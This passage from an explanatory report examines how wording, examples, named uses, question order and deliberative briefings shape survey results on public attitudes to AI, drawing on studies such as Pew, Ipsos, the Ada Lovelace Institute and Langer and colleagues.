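Calculated from the reliabilities, the average correlation between statements is about .38 in both subscales, so the favourable one is more reliable only because it has more statements. A single statement would have a reliability of about .38, which is a good argument against using one question to find out what an individual thinks.

Schepman and Rodway checked whether the scale measured more than agreement with its own statements by asking the same people how comfortable they were with 42 uses of AI taken from newspaper stories. The favourable subscale correlated at .65 with comfort with data-heavy or automated tasks, and at .68 with comfort with tasks that need human judgement. The unfavourable subscale correlated at .46 and .36, respectively. People's general attitudes are therefore related to their reactions to particular uses. But everyone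 rated the general statements first, which may have made their later answers more consistent with those ratings.

It is less clear whether there is one attitude to measure. Schepman and Rodway tested whether the 20 statements could form a single scale running from hostile to keen, and found that they clearly could not. An index of how close the statements came to having a single dimension was .67, against a usual minimum of .95. They advise against combining the subscales into an overall score. The favourable statements that were kept were mostly about usefulness, and the unfavourable ones were mostly about unease and dystopian fears. Ipsos's question about benefits and Pew's question about concern differ in the same way.

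A more mundane explanation is acquiescence bias. Someone who agreed with every statement would appear both enthusiastic about AI and afraid of it, and enough such people would make a single attitude look like two separate ones.

High reliability also doesn't show that respondents were judging the same thing. If one person pictures medical scanners throughout, another pictures drones, and each answers all 20 statements consistently, the consistent difference between them raises alpha. Nor does alpha show whether the shared definition shifted people's answers. If mentioning robots and cameras made everyone half a point more uneasy about every statement, the correlations between statements, and therefore alpha, would not change.

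The way researchers select statements also makes it harder to tell how worried the public is. The final scale excludes the three unfavourable statements with the most agreement, which were that AI threatens job security (75 of 99 people), that the respondent worried about AI mining personal data (67), and that AI should be banned from life-or-death decisions (67). Researchers choose statements for a scale because they help tell people apart, and a worry that most people share may not do that well.

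### Old order effects in twelve countries

If people have real opinions, the effects of question order should follow from them in some regular way. In *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018) repeated two old American experiments with 25,640 people in 12 countries.

One experiment, from 1947, used questions about whether labour unions and businesses should be allowed to spend money on election campaigns. As with the question about Communist reporters, answering about one side makes people think about treating the other fairly. This should affect answers only where people already prefer one group, and the results largely fit that pattern. The order effect appeared in the United States, Canada, the Netherlands, Britain, Denmark and Taiwan, where people rated the two groups differently, but not in Germany, Norway or Sweden, where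 they rated them about the same. Iceland was the exception. People there preferred businesses, but asking about businesses first did not raise support for unions, while asking about unions first raised support for businesses further.

The other experiment, from 1979, was about abortion. Fewer people supported it for a married woman who wants no more children if they had just been asked about abortion when the baby is likely to have a serious defect. The effect appeared in every country except Japan, though in one of the two American samples it fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The drops ranged from 3 points in Sweden to 21 in Germany. Contrast between the two reasons is a natural explanation, but it doesn't easily fit the results from Denmark, Norway and Sweden, where the effect appeared even though people found the two reasons equally acceptable when asked about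 either one first. Stark and colleagues suggest that yes-or-no answers may have been too crude to reveal a difference.

The results on campaign money support the idea that people bring real preferences to a survey, but they also show a weakness of random ordering. Among Americans asked about unions first, 43% approved of union spending and 43% then approved of business spending. Among those asked about businesses first, 37% approved of business spending and 38% then approved of union spending. The two groups' first answers, which no earlier question on the subject had influenced, favoured unions by 6 points. A pollster who randomised the order and pooled the answers would report roughly 40% for each and conclude that Americans had no preference. Random ordering averages over the order effects, and the average needn't match what people would have said if asked only one of the questions.

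Question order affected comparisons between countries much less. Stark and colleagues correlated each country's result when a question came first with its result when the same question came second. The correlations ranged from .91 to .99 across the four questions. They conclude that researchers comparing countries would have found nearly the same thing with either order. That seems right for the overall pattern, but even with a correlation of .91, the gap between two countries can change considerably. On abortion for a woman who wants no more children, Canada and one of the German samples tied at 80% when the question came first. When it came second, Canada was ahead by 72% to 60%.

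### Which findings about AI survive a change of question

People who trust careful polling can also check whether differently worded surveys give similar results. GovAI's review allows this comparison for surveys about AI, at least up to 2024. The 2023 British polls it includes show how widely results on general sentiment can differ.

| What the poll asked | Favourable | Unfavourable | In between |
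|---|---|---|---|
| Impact on society from 0 to 10 (May) | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| Optimistic or pessimistic about the overall impact (May) | 19% | 35% | 34% |
| Net impact on society (August) | 14% | 25% | 58% |
| More benefits or more risks (October) | 38% | 48% | Not reported |
| More benefits, more risks or equal (2023) | 14% | 28% | 43% |

Two polls from the same month differ on which side is larger. Still, in the three polls that have a middle column and didn't use a 0 to 10 scale, there were about two unfavourable answers for every favourable one. The percentages vary mainly because the share of people in the middle varies. Page would expect this kind of regularity, though the 0 to 10 question doesn't fit it.

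Americans' answers about their feelings toward AI are more consistent. GovAI reports that in August 2023, 52% told Pew they were more concerned than excited and 10% said they were more excited than concerned, nearly the same as the 2026 figures. Ipsos found 63% nervous about AI products in 2023, one point below its 2025 figure. In a March 2024 YouGov poll that let people pick several feelings, 49% chose "concerned" and 19% "excited". The 2025 Ipsos and YouGov polls still showed no such agreement when they asked people to weigh benefits against drawbacks.

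People also consistently expect AI to eliminate jobs, but mostly other people's jobs. In a 2023 British poll, 64% expected automation to destroy more jobs than it created and 7% expected the opposite, but only 14% worried about its effect on their own job. Other surveys in GovAI's review show a similar gap.

The most widely repeated finding is support for regulation. In four American polls from 2023, between 55% and 70% of respondents supported government regulation of AI or a federal agency to do it. When a 2021 survey asked about regulating particular uses, support for regulation was below half for most of them but still far exceeded opposition. The size of the opposition is much less certain, since it was 41% in one poll about a new agency and 14% in another.

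Findings about trust in technology companies depend more on the question. In July 2023, 82% of American voters agreed that technology executives can't be trusted to regulate the AI industry themselves. Three months later, 48% of Americans said they trusted technology companies to make sure their AI was safe, and 44% said they didn't. The questions differ in substance, but the first was worded in terms of distrust and the second in terms of trust, and more people agreed than disagreed with each.

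Agreement between differently worded polls is good evidence that a finding doesn't come from one poll's phrasing, but it can't rule out an influence that all the wordings share. GovAI points out that surveys on regulation tend not to mention its costs or feasibility. Polls that leave these out could all overstate support and still agree with one another.

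## The view that people should be asked about named uses, or after learning more

Some researchers think answers to a poll about AI are worth little unless the pollster gives people more detail, such as which AI the question means or what the drawbacks of regulation are. On this view, pollsters should name a specific use if "AI" is too broad for anyone to have a useful opinion about it, and they should inform people before asking if most have never had a reason to think about the subject.

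### Asking about one use at a time

Researchers at Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute argue that surveys with broad definitions of AI, such as those by Pew and Ipsos, reveal little about particular applications. In late 2024 they asked 3,513 adults in the UK about eight specific uses. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) gives the results. Respondents saw a general definition of AI, then said how beneficial and how concerning they found each use.

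| Use | Had heard of it | Found it beneficial | Found it concerning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition for policing and surveillance | 90% | 91% | 39% |
| General-purpose language models, such as ChatGPT | 61% | 63% | 47% |
| Robotic care assistants | 24% | 55% | 58% |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 18% | 47% | 59% |
| Driverless cars | 93% | 45% | 75% |
| Mental health chatbots | 25% | 36% | 63% |

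The other two uses were examining a scan to assess the risk of cancer, which 86% found beneficial, and assessing how likely someone is to repay a loan. A single figure for "AI" would not show the gap of 55 percentage points between police facial recognition and mental health chatbots.

A question about AI in general would also hide differences between groups. Language models were seen as beneficial by 80% of both Black and Asian respondents, compared with 63% of the public. More of them were also worried about police facial recognition (57% of Black and 52% of Asian respondents, compared with 39% of the public). These two differences could cancel out in answers to a general question, making the groups look much like everyone else.

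People can still have mixed views when asked about a named use. 91% found police facial recognition beneficial and 39% found it concerning, so at least about 30% must have found it both.

Wording still matters, because a survey has to describe each use somehow. This one described mental health chatbots as tools that private companies usually develop and sometimes charge for. Respondents might have been more positive about a free service from the National Health Service. The researchers also warn against drawing strong conclusions from the difference between responses to these chatbots and to language models, because the chatbots may run on language models and respondents may not have realised this.

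The use also mattered in an older wave of the UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI*. People had to choose between two possible applications of AI, and the application itself generally influenced them more than its risks or benefits. They were especially positive about using AI to identify people in need of financial support. This resembles assessing eligibility for welfare benefits, which fewer than half of the Ada Lovelace Institute's respondents found beneficial. The surveys differ in date and format, so the comparison is loose, but "assessing eligibility", unlike "identifying people in need", suggests turning some people away as well as finding people to help.

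### When people don't distinguish much between uses

An American study found much smaller differences. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) reports a May 2021 survey of 3,524 adults. The survey asked about AI in general and six uses: predictive policing, automating work, medical diagnosis, self-driving cars, personalised content and autonomous weapons. For each use, people said whether they and society would benefit, whether AI should be used, and whether it should be "carefully managed" or regulated by the government. Public support for using and governing AI was largely similar across the six uses.

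The researchers put the same questions to 425 students finishing an AI course in an online master's programme, most of whom worked in technology. The students distinguished much more sharply between uses than the public did. They overwhelmingly supported using AI for medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and automation, which divided the public. Both groups were wary of its use in weapons, predictive policing and recommendation systems.

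The public may have judged the uses similarly because everyone first read about one benefit and one harm of each, which could make them all seem about equally attractive. Before the questions on medicine, for example, people read that AI can detect diseases earlier and more accurately than doctors, but that some fear it will occasionally make mistakes that doctors can't explain. But the students read the same texts and still distinguished between the uses, though they also had more to compare, since they judged all six uses and each member of the public judged only three. Careless answering doesn't explain the public's similar ratings, since the finding held when the least attentive respondents were excluded.

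Perhaps many people in 2021 knew too little about these uses to judge them separately and relied on a broader attitude instead. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that general values, including scepticism about new technology, strongly predicted attitudes to AI. If people were relying on a broader attitude, naming a use clarifies the question but doesn't give them an opinion about that use.

In the same analysis, people who expected AI to be beneficial were more willing to see it used, but expecting benefits had no comparable influence on whether they wanted it managed or regulated. So if a survey finds that people see benefits in AI cancer scanning, lawmakers shouldn't assume that the public wants few rules for it.

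### The case for leaving names out

Some questions about AI don't concern any present use. Asking people about AI in loans and X-rays, for example, can't show whether they want to ban machines smarter than humans. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that 63% of respondents supported such a ban in one 2023 wave of the AI, Morality, and Sentience survey, which studies how Americans think about AI that might have a mind.

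Anthis and colleagues want to ask the same questions for years, so their main survey mostly avoids naming particular systems. GPT-3 was well known in 2021, but a question about it might mean little to later respondents. They accept that people will interpret "robots/AIs" differently depending on their background and on public discussion at the time, and they regard those interpretations as part of the public opinion they want to measure.

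This makes sense for a survey about AI as an idea, but the definition in the main survey still gives examples, "robots, virtual copies of human brains, or computer programs that solve problems". These are very different from Pew's examples of speech and picture recognition, and probably more likely to suggest a machine with a mind.

In a 2023 supplement, Anthis and colleagues asked specifically about current large language models. On a scale from 0 to 100, people gave them an average of 57.7 for analytical thinking and 32.7 for experiencing emotions. In the main survey, the averages for AI without a named type were 67.1 and 36.8. People asked about AI in general were apparently thinking of something more capable than a chatbot. However, the comparison is imperfect because the two samples answered different questionnaires, partly at different times.

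Answers varied even among abstract types of AI. The main survey asked how much moral concern people should show for 11 kinds of AI, on a scale from 1 to 5. Averages ranged from 2.46 for video game characters to 3.43 for exact digital copies of human brains. An answer about "robots/AIs" presumably depends on which of these a respondent thinks of.

### How the list of uses becomes the new set of examples

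Naming uses moves the problem from the definition to the list. Suppose that 80% of a population approves of each medical use of AI and 40% approves of each policing use. One polling company asks about six medical uses and two policing uses, and another asks about two medical and six policing. If $w$ is the share of medical uses on the list, average approval is

$$80w + 40(1 - w) = 40 + 40w.$$

The first company finds average approval of $40 + 40 \times 0.75 = 70\%$ and reports that the public likes AI. The second finds $40 + 40 \times 0.25 = 50\%$ and reports that the public is split. Both companies surveyed the same population and measured approval of every use correctly.

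The choice of uses could also have changed the average in the British survey. If the survey had covered only police facial recognition, cancer scans and language models, an average of 80% would have found AI beneficial. If it had covered only welfare assessment, driverless cars and mental health chatbots, the average would have been 43%.

The obvious response is to report each use separately instead of averaging. The Ada Lovelace Institute mostly does this, but it also reports that perceived benefit outweighs concern for four of the eight uses, a count that depends on which uses are on the list. The first wave, in 2022, covered 17 uses, as Modhvadia explains in *How do people feel about AI?*, a talk about the two surveys. For the second wave, the researchers cut the list so that everyone could answer every question, which would give them enough answers from smaller groups.

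A better list wouldn't fully solve the problem. Pollsters can sample people at random because they have a nearly complete list of addresses, but nobody has a complete list of AI uses, and it isn't clear what counts as a single use. Facial recognition might be one use or three (finding missing children, checking passports and watching a protest). Splitting a popular use into three would raise the average even if no one's opinion changed. Weighting uses by how many people they affect would make weather forecasts count for more than weapons, and weighting them by importance would require someone to decide what is important.

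These limitations don't justify going back to asking about AI without naming a use. A minister deciding whether the police may use facial recognition can learn something from an answer about that use, whatever other uses the survey lists. Naming the use also lets researchers ask about the same scenario later and see whether acceptance has changed. Problems arise when someone treats the answers as a verdict on AI in general.

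People may also know nothing about the use a survey names. Only 18% of British respondents had heard of AI for assessing welfare eligibility, so most of those who judged it probably relied on its name, the description and whatever these brought to mind. Some researchers therefore prefer to teach people about a use before asking what they think of it.

### How deliberative polls work

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the late 1980s to find out what people would think about an issue if they had a good chance to consider it. Organisers recruit a random, representative sample and give everyone a questionnaire, according to Democracy Technologies. The participants then spend about a weekend discussing the issue, in person or online, and answer the questions again.

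Participants normally get briefing materials with arguments on several sides. They talk in small groups, and each group agrees on questions that experts then answer in sessions for everyone. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes a forum on generative AI that worked this way, with about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. A control group of about 1,000 people answered both questionnaires without deliberating.

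The control group is there because people may change their minds for other reasons, such as something in the news that week. If $T$ stands for the participants' support and $C$ for the control group's, the estimated effect of deliberation is

$$(T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}).$$

Suppose support for an AI system rises from 45% to 57% among the participants and from 46% to 49% in the control group. The organisers should credit deliberation with 9 points, not 12, because support rose 3 points in the group that didn't deliberate.

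*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports on a Norwegian poll that used this design. Participants deliberated on three possible uses of AI in public services: decisions about where to settle refugees, a welfare-to-work programme, and parole. Afterwards, they knew more about these uses and were more supportive overall of using AI in these decisions.

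This is better evidence than a survey showing that well-informed people like AI more, because people who already like AI may read more about it. But it doesn't show that knowledge caused the change. The participants also heard other people's opinions, met experts and spent a long time taking the idea of AI in government seriously. Any of these could have made the idea seem more normal.

Deliberative polls also tend to be small, because they are expensive and ask a lot of people. In October 2025, 202 Americans took part in a national deliberation, and another 52 people took part from Colorado, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. For a simple random sample, the margin of error on a share near one half would be about 7 points for the national group and 14 for Colorado. (Measuring the same people twice makes changes in opinion somewhat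 easier to detect than these margins suggest.)

### A quicker version, with figures

The Program for Public Consultation, a research group at the University of Maryland, runs surveys called policymaking simulations. Respondents read a briefing on a proposal, judge arguments for and against it, and then make a recommendation. They don't discuss it with anyone, so the surveys can include far more people than group discussions can.

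In the summer of 2025, the Program for Public Consultation asked 1,202 American adults about AI programs that make important decisions about people in areas such as healthcare, banking and employment. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports that, after a briefing and arguments, 79% wanted to require new programs of this kind to pass a government test before use. In a national survey of 2,509 adults in February 2026, 78% favoured a similar proposal. These respondents seem to have answered without a briefing or arguments, since the Program's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) mentions them only for the earlier surveys from which it took its questions.

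If so, informing people made almost no difference here. Results on a treaty to ban autonomous weapons are similar. Support was 81% in the group's 2024 simulation, 74% in 2025, according to the Program for Public Consultation, and 79% in the 2026 survey. The two simulations differ from each other by more than either differs from the later survey. (The 2024 simulation, which Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024) describe in *Artificial Intelligence*, sampled registered voters, while the later surveys sampled all adults.)

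These figures make it less likely that people support regulation in polls only because nobody has mentioned the drawbacks. The respondents in 2025 had read arguments against government testing, and four in five still wanted it. But the group chose the proposals in its 2026 questions because earlier surveys had found support for them in both parties. A briefing could change people's answers much more on a proposal that divides them.

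### Briefings choose examples too

The 2025 briefing compared advance testing of AI programs to the way "the government requires testing new drugs". The comparison is helpful, but it also gives people the standard they apply to drugs, and few people want to take an untested drug. A comparison with ordinary office software, which companies can sell without a government test, might have made the proposal seem excessive. The wording the group has published from 2026 doesn't mention drugs, and support was almost the same, so the comparison probably had little effect, though the organisers could not have known that beforehand.

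Experts from each side reviewed the content of the 2025 survey, which should catch one-sided arguments but is less likely to catch a one-sided choice of cases. Reviewers can agree that the arguments about parole are fair without asking why parole was chosen. In Norway, participants considered three decisions that public officials already make, and became more favourable to AI. A poll on facial recognition at protests could have used equally balanced materials and ended with less support for AI. The American deliberation in October 2025 dealt with a Colorado law on predictive algorithms that make decisions about people, and left out generative AI such as ChatGPT.

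It can be hard to tell whether people's answers changed because they learned more or because the examples changed. In 2023 Meta, which makes chatbots, used a deliberative forum to gather public input on how chatbots should behave. *Navigating the Future of AI* (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024) reports that 1,545 people took part, from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. People who had not used chatbots were much less willing than users to let them be offensive. According to the report, such gaps between users and non-users generally narrowed after deliberation, because both groups moved towards each other.

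This could mean that users and non-users learned from each other, but averaging alone would produce the same pattern. Suppose a user has two examples of AI in mind, which he rates 7 out of 10, and a non-user has two that she rates 4. A briefing gives them the same four new examples, which both rate 6. His average falls to $(2 \times 7 + 4 \times 6)/6 = 6.33$ and hers rises to $(2 \times 4 + 4 \times 6)/6 = 5.33$. The gap shrinks from 3 points to 1, although neither has reconsidered their original examples. If both had rated the new examples 2, the gap would also have shrunk to 1 point, but their averages would have been 3.67 and 2.67.

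Comparing participants with a control group that doesn't deliberate can't separate these explanations, because the control group gets no briefing. Organisers would need to randomly assign participants to one of two briefings, equally accurate and balanced but built around different uses of AI. If both groups ended up with similar opinions of AI, that would be good evidence that deliberation does more than replace one set of examples with another.

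Fishkin's method estimates what the public would think under better conditions, not what it thinks now, even if the briefing is perfect. Deliberation is meant to make participants unlike the population they came from, most of whom will never read the materials or question an expert. Someone who wants to know how voters will react to a new law next month also needs answers from people who haven't been briefed.

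Opinions formed at the event may not last either, since stopping to think made less-informed people's answers less stable in Zaller and Feldman's interviews. Participants who answer a questionnaire at the end of a weekend still have the briefing fresh in their minds. Asking them and the control group again six months later would show how much of the change had lasted.

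## How much do terms, definitions and listed examples change answers?

Researchers have tested the effect of examples mostly in surveys about things like food and social media. In experiments about AI, they have more often changed the name of the technology or given people something to read about it.

### Food, multitasking and Facebook

Tourangeau, Conrad and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Providing Examples in Survey Questions*, asked people what they ate and varied the examples in the questions. People reported eating more when the examples were common foods than when they were rarely eaten. Atypical examples changed answers more than typical ones, probably because people think of the typical ones anyway. Someone asked about vegetables will think of carrots, but might forget the lettuce in a sandwich or wonder whether chips count. By the same logic, adding "such as ChatGPT" to a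 question about AI should change answers little now that so many people use chatbots. Adding "such as spam filters" should change them more, because few of Gallup's respondents seemed to think of everyday software as AI.

Examples made some answers about food more accurate. People who had to name foods themselves left out items that people tended to report when they had a list, but they left out fewer of the foods that the question gave as examples. A more complete answer is better here because what someone ate is a matter of fact, whereas no fact settles which kinds of AI a person should have in mind when saying how worried they are.

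Examples can also lead people to report fewer of the cases that aren't listed. *Using examples to increase recall in self-administered questionnaires* describes a field experiment with 2,137 adults on Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Its results generally fitted the prediction that examples increase recall when they name events that don't come to mind easily, but may reduce it when they name events that do. In *I Say, They Say* (2021), a telephone survey experiment on multitasking, one group's question mentioned watching television or watching children, another's mentioned walking or talking with someone, and a third group got no examples. The examples didn't increase the number of activities people reported, but people reported more of the activities in the examples and fewer of the others.

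These questions are all about behaviour, but Aizpurua, Bottoni and Fitzgerald (2022), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, tested a question about an attitude. They used a web panel of 1,944 people in Estonia, Great Britain and Slovenia, and asked half about their confidence in social media and the other half about their confidence in "social media like Facebook and Twitter". With the examples, 14.3% had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence, compared with 21.0% without them, and 28.7% had no confidence at all, compared with 23.7%. The effect was small, with a Cramér's V of 0.102 (a measure of the association between two sets of categories, from 0 to 1).

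The next screens listed 15 platforms and asked which ones people had considered. Nearly eight in ten said they had considered Facebook, whether or not the question mentioned it, and both groups reported considering between four and five platforms on average. Only Snapchat and "other" differed significantly, and both were less common in the group that saw the examples. With 15 comparisons, one such difference could easily arise by chance. So the examples lowered confidence without much changing which platforms people said they had considered. The examples may have given Facebook and Twitter more weight in people's judgments, but people may also be bad at reporting what they were just thinking about.

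The effect varied considerably by country and education. The examples made almost no difference in Great Britain and Estonia, and most of the effect came from Slovenia, where the fewest people used social media. They also made no difference among people with university-level education. This pattern is roughly what the set-size principle predicts, if Slovenians already had fewer platforms in mind. Aizpurua and colleagues prefer another explanation for the education result, that less able respondents put less effort into thinking beyond the examples. Either way, using the same examples in every country can distort comparisons between countries.

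### Ten names for a decision-making system

Journalists, lawmakers and researchers have many names for software that makes or helps make decisions about people. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) tested ten that had appeared in earlier research: algorithm, automated system, artificial intelligence, computer, computer program, decision support system, machine learning, technical system, robot and sophisticated statistical model. In their first study, 397 adults, most of them British, each answered questions about one randomly chosen term. The researchers didn't explain what the system did or how it worked.

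The participants rated six properties. The table gives the share of the variance in each rating that the term explained. The share would be 100% if ratings differed between terms but not among people who saw the same term. With ten terms and 397 people, chance alone would produce about 2%.

| Property | Variance explained by the term |
|---|---|
| Familiarity | 44% |
| Tangibility (having a clear picture or shape in mind) | 36% |
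| Competence | 18% |
| Controllability by humans | 14% |
| Humanlike qualities | 14% |
| Complexity | 11% |

People thought artificial intelligence was more complex than a computer or an automated system, and more humanlike than systems described by most of the other terms. They also thought it was harder to control than a computer, a computer program or a robot.

These effects are large, but they may be weaker evidence than they first seem that people build answers from whatever comes to mind. The ten terms aren't synonyms. A computer is more familiar than a sophisticated statistical model, so much of the 44% may only reflect people using the words correctly. The figures for control and humanlike qualities are more troubling for pollsters, because researchers and officials use these terms interchangeably for the same software.

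Langer and colleagues also asked participants for an example of the term that they had heard of or used. The answers could show whether ratings for "robot" and "artificial intelligence" differed because the terms brought different examples to mind, but the researchers left them out of the article and offer them on request.

Next, the participants rated how well the system would do each of thirteen tasks, from 1 (worse than a human) to 5 (better than a human). The term had no significant effect on these ratings. Average ratings varied by 0.18 points across the ten terms and by 1.84 points across the thirteen tasks. According to the study's statistical model, people who read "artificial intelligence" rated it about 3.8 for predicting the weather and 1.9 for diagnosing mental illness. No other term differed significantly from "artificial intelligence". The largest difference was for "decision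 support system", which scored 0.14 points lower (95% confidence interval from 0.41 lower to 0.13 higher). The term could still have a modest effect, but one much smaller than the differences between tasks.

This is good evidence that pollsters should ask about named uses. Once people know a question is about X-rays or job interviews, the name of the machine seems to matter little. Langer and colleagues suggest another explanation for the null result. Every rating compared the system with a human, so people may have treated all ten terms as "not a human" and ignored the differences between them. Asking how well the system would do each task, without mentioning humans, would help decide between the two explanations.

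### Six names in two workplaces

The second study had 622 participants and used vignettes, which are short invented scenarios. Langer and colleagues took two from an earlier experiment by Lee. In one, a factory worker called Chris is assigned a machine part to check, based on data about which parts have worn out before. In the other, Chris works in a customer service centre, and his performance is evaluated from the content and tone of his recorded calls. Depending on the version, the decision was made by an algorithm, an automated system, artificial intelligence, a computer program, a robot, a sophisticated statistical model or a human manager. Each participant read one version of one scenario, then rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was for Chris and how much they trusted it to be a good one.

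| | Average fairness across the six terms | Average trust across the six terms |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating Chris's calls | 3.00 to 4.05 | 2.48 to 3.67 |
| Assigning Chris a part to check | 5.56 to 5.91 | 4.60 to 5.28 |

The task again mattered more than the term. Assigning parts scored at least 1.5 points higher on fairness than evaluating calls, whichever term was used for each. But this time the term also had a significant effect. People thought evaluation by an algorithm or a sophisticated statistical model was fairer than evaluation by artificial intelligence, and they trusted the algorithm, the statistical model and the robot more than artificial intelligence. Langer and colleagues call these overall effects, but because of how they coded their regression, the figures apply only to evaluating calls.

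No term got the highest ratings for every task. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the highest ratings for evaluating calls and the lowest for assigning parts. Langer and colleagues tentatively suggest that people pay more attention to the term when they dislike the idea of a machine doing the task, because they are looking for something to judge it by.

Some of the gap between terms is noise, because only about 44 people read each version of the call-centre scenario. If individual fairness ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a reasonable assumption for a seven-point scale, the highest and lowest averages among six groups of 44 would typically differ by about 0.6 points even if the term had no effect. The gap was 1.05 points for evaluating calls, so the term probably did have some effect there. The 0.35-point gap for assigning parts is no bigger than chance would produce.

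Participants also answered seven questions about procedural justice, such as whether the procedure was free of bias. The term had no significant effect on the average of their answers. This fits the view that careful measurement recovers real opinions. Langer and colleagues suggest that a term may raise answers to one question and lower answers to another, so that its effects cancel out in the average. Averaging would not cancel out an effect that ran in the same direction on all seven questions. The term may also affect ratings of fairness and trust but not of procedural justice, however many questions researchers use. Asking seven questions about trust would better test whether averaging removes the term's effect.

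### Did the name decide whether an earlier study replicated?

Lee's participants thought an algorithm was less fair and less trustworthy than a human manager at evaluating work, but not significantly so at assigning it. Langer and colleagues got the same results with all six terms, except for trust in assigning work. People's trust in a "computer program" or a "robot" to assign work didn't differ significantly from their trust in the manager, but they trusted systems described by the other four terms significantly less, including "algorithm", the term Lee had used.

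Langer and colleagues conclude that the choice of term could have decided whether their study supported Lee's. They are right that a team that tested only "robot" would have reported a successful replication, while a team that tested only "artificial intelligence" would have reported a failure. But the term can't explain why their result differed from Lee's, because it differed even when they used Lee's own term. With about 45 people per group, chance could easily put one term just below the significance threshold and another just above it. Only a direct comparison between "robot" and "algorithm" could show that people trust one more than the other.

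Two other experiments that Langer and colleagues discuss raise a similar puzzle. Lee found that people preferred a human to an "algorithm" for hiring, while Marcinkowski and colleagues found that people preferred an "AI technology" to a human for university admissions. The different terms may partly explain these results, but only if people view AI more favourably than algorithms, and in the call-centre scenario they preferred the algorithm to artificial intelligence. The difference between hiring and university admissions seems at least as likely to be responsible.

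### Tests from before ChatGPT

Two older American experiments tested what people count as AI and whether frightening pictures change their opinions of it. They are mainly of historical interest now, because chatbots have changed what people know about AI.

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, showed 2,000 Americans ten technologies each, including Google Search, driverless cars and industrial robots. They asked which ones used AI, automation, machine learning or robotics, with one of those four terms chosen at random. The term significantly changed the answers for every technology except social robots. For each of the other nine, it explained only 1% to 8% of the variance, calculated from the test statistics in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*. Some respondents were also careless, and those who rushed were more likely to miss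 obvious answers, such as industrial robots under "robotics".

In the same survey, people said whether "AI", "AI and robots" or "robots" should be carefully managed. The wording made no significant difference (p = .146), and the averages differed by less than a tenth of a point. So the choice of word affected which technologies people counted, but not whether they wanted them managed. People may have stable opinions on this question, or so many may agree that a change of wording has little room to shift the average. In the version about AI and robots, 82% of Americans agreed and 6% disagreed.

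*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested pictures and short arguments on 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a definition of AI that mentioned computers "being able to think for themselves". Some people then read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Others read that it could disrupt lives and even end humanity, and the rest read both statements or neither. Each person also saw pictures of the virtual assistants Siri and Alexa, friendly-looking robots, or murderous machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, or saw no pictures.

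On a scale from 0 to 4, support for AI averaged 2.59 after the hopeful statement and 2.41 after the frightening one, a reported difference of 0.17 standard deviations. Neither average differed significantly from the 2.50 among people who read no statement. The pictures had no significant effect on their own, but they made some difference in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) when the hopeful statement appeared with pictures of Siri and Alexa, and lowest (2.22) when the frightening one appeared with the film machines. These were the most extreme of 16 groups, so the gap between them probably overstates the effect.

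The pictures only supplied examples, unlike the statements, which made an argument without giving one. If judgments simply moved towards whatever had just come to mind, a picture of the Terminator should have lowered support for AI. Perhaps people had already thought of the Terminator, as the food experiments would suggest. They may also have decided that a film villain isn't a case of real AI, in which case the inclusion/exclusion model would not predict assimilation.

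### Describing AI as if it were human

Critics often complain that journalists and companies describe AI in human terms, such as writing that a chatbot "thinks" or "hallucinates". If such words change what people believe AI can do, a survey that uses the word "decides" could get different answers from one that uses "calculates".

Between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues tested whether humanlike descriptions of AI change Americans' views of it (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages adapted from published articles. Some read about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and others about recommendation systems, which suggest things to buy or watch. Each text came in two versions. For example, one version described recommendation systems as "smart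 engines" and the other as "complex sets of algorithms" that companies use. A fifth group read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. The analysis covered the 815 responses from people who passed a reading test.

A non-significant result in an ordinary test can mean either that there is no effect or that there is too little evidence to detect one, so Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how probable the results would be under two hypotheses, here that the humanlike language has no effect and that it has one. When they combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, which covered responsibility for harm, loss of human control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's impact on society. The result was inconclusive for the remaining measure, whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, there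 was weak evidence of an effect on that measure, evidence of no effect on seven others, and no clear result on the remaining five.

People who read the articles about danger did take a more negative view of AI's impact on society afterwards, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. They also had less confidence in safety testing, although this is less certain because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading. The evidence favoured no change in views about whether AI will replace human workers, and was inconclusive about whether views on loss of human control changed.

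Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. They cite two earlier experiments, by Inie and colleagues and by Dorsch and Deroy, that also found no overall effect of humanlike or trust-related language on judgments of AI products. Pollsters therefore probably don't need to worry about whether to write "decides" or "calculates", though these results don't rule out a gradual effect from years of reading about machines that think.

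The experiment doesn't test the effect of examples, because both versions of each text describe the same technology. None of the planned comparisons tests whether reading about language models rather than recommendation systems changed people's opinions of AI in general.

### What a definition does

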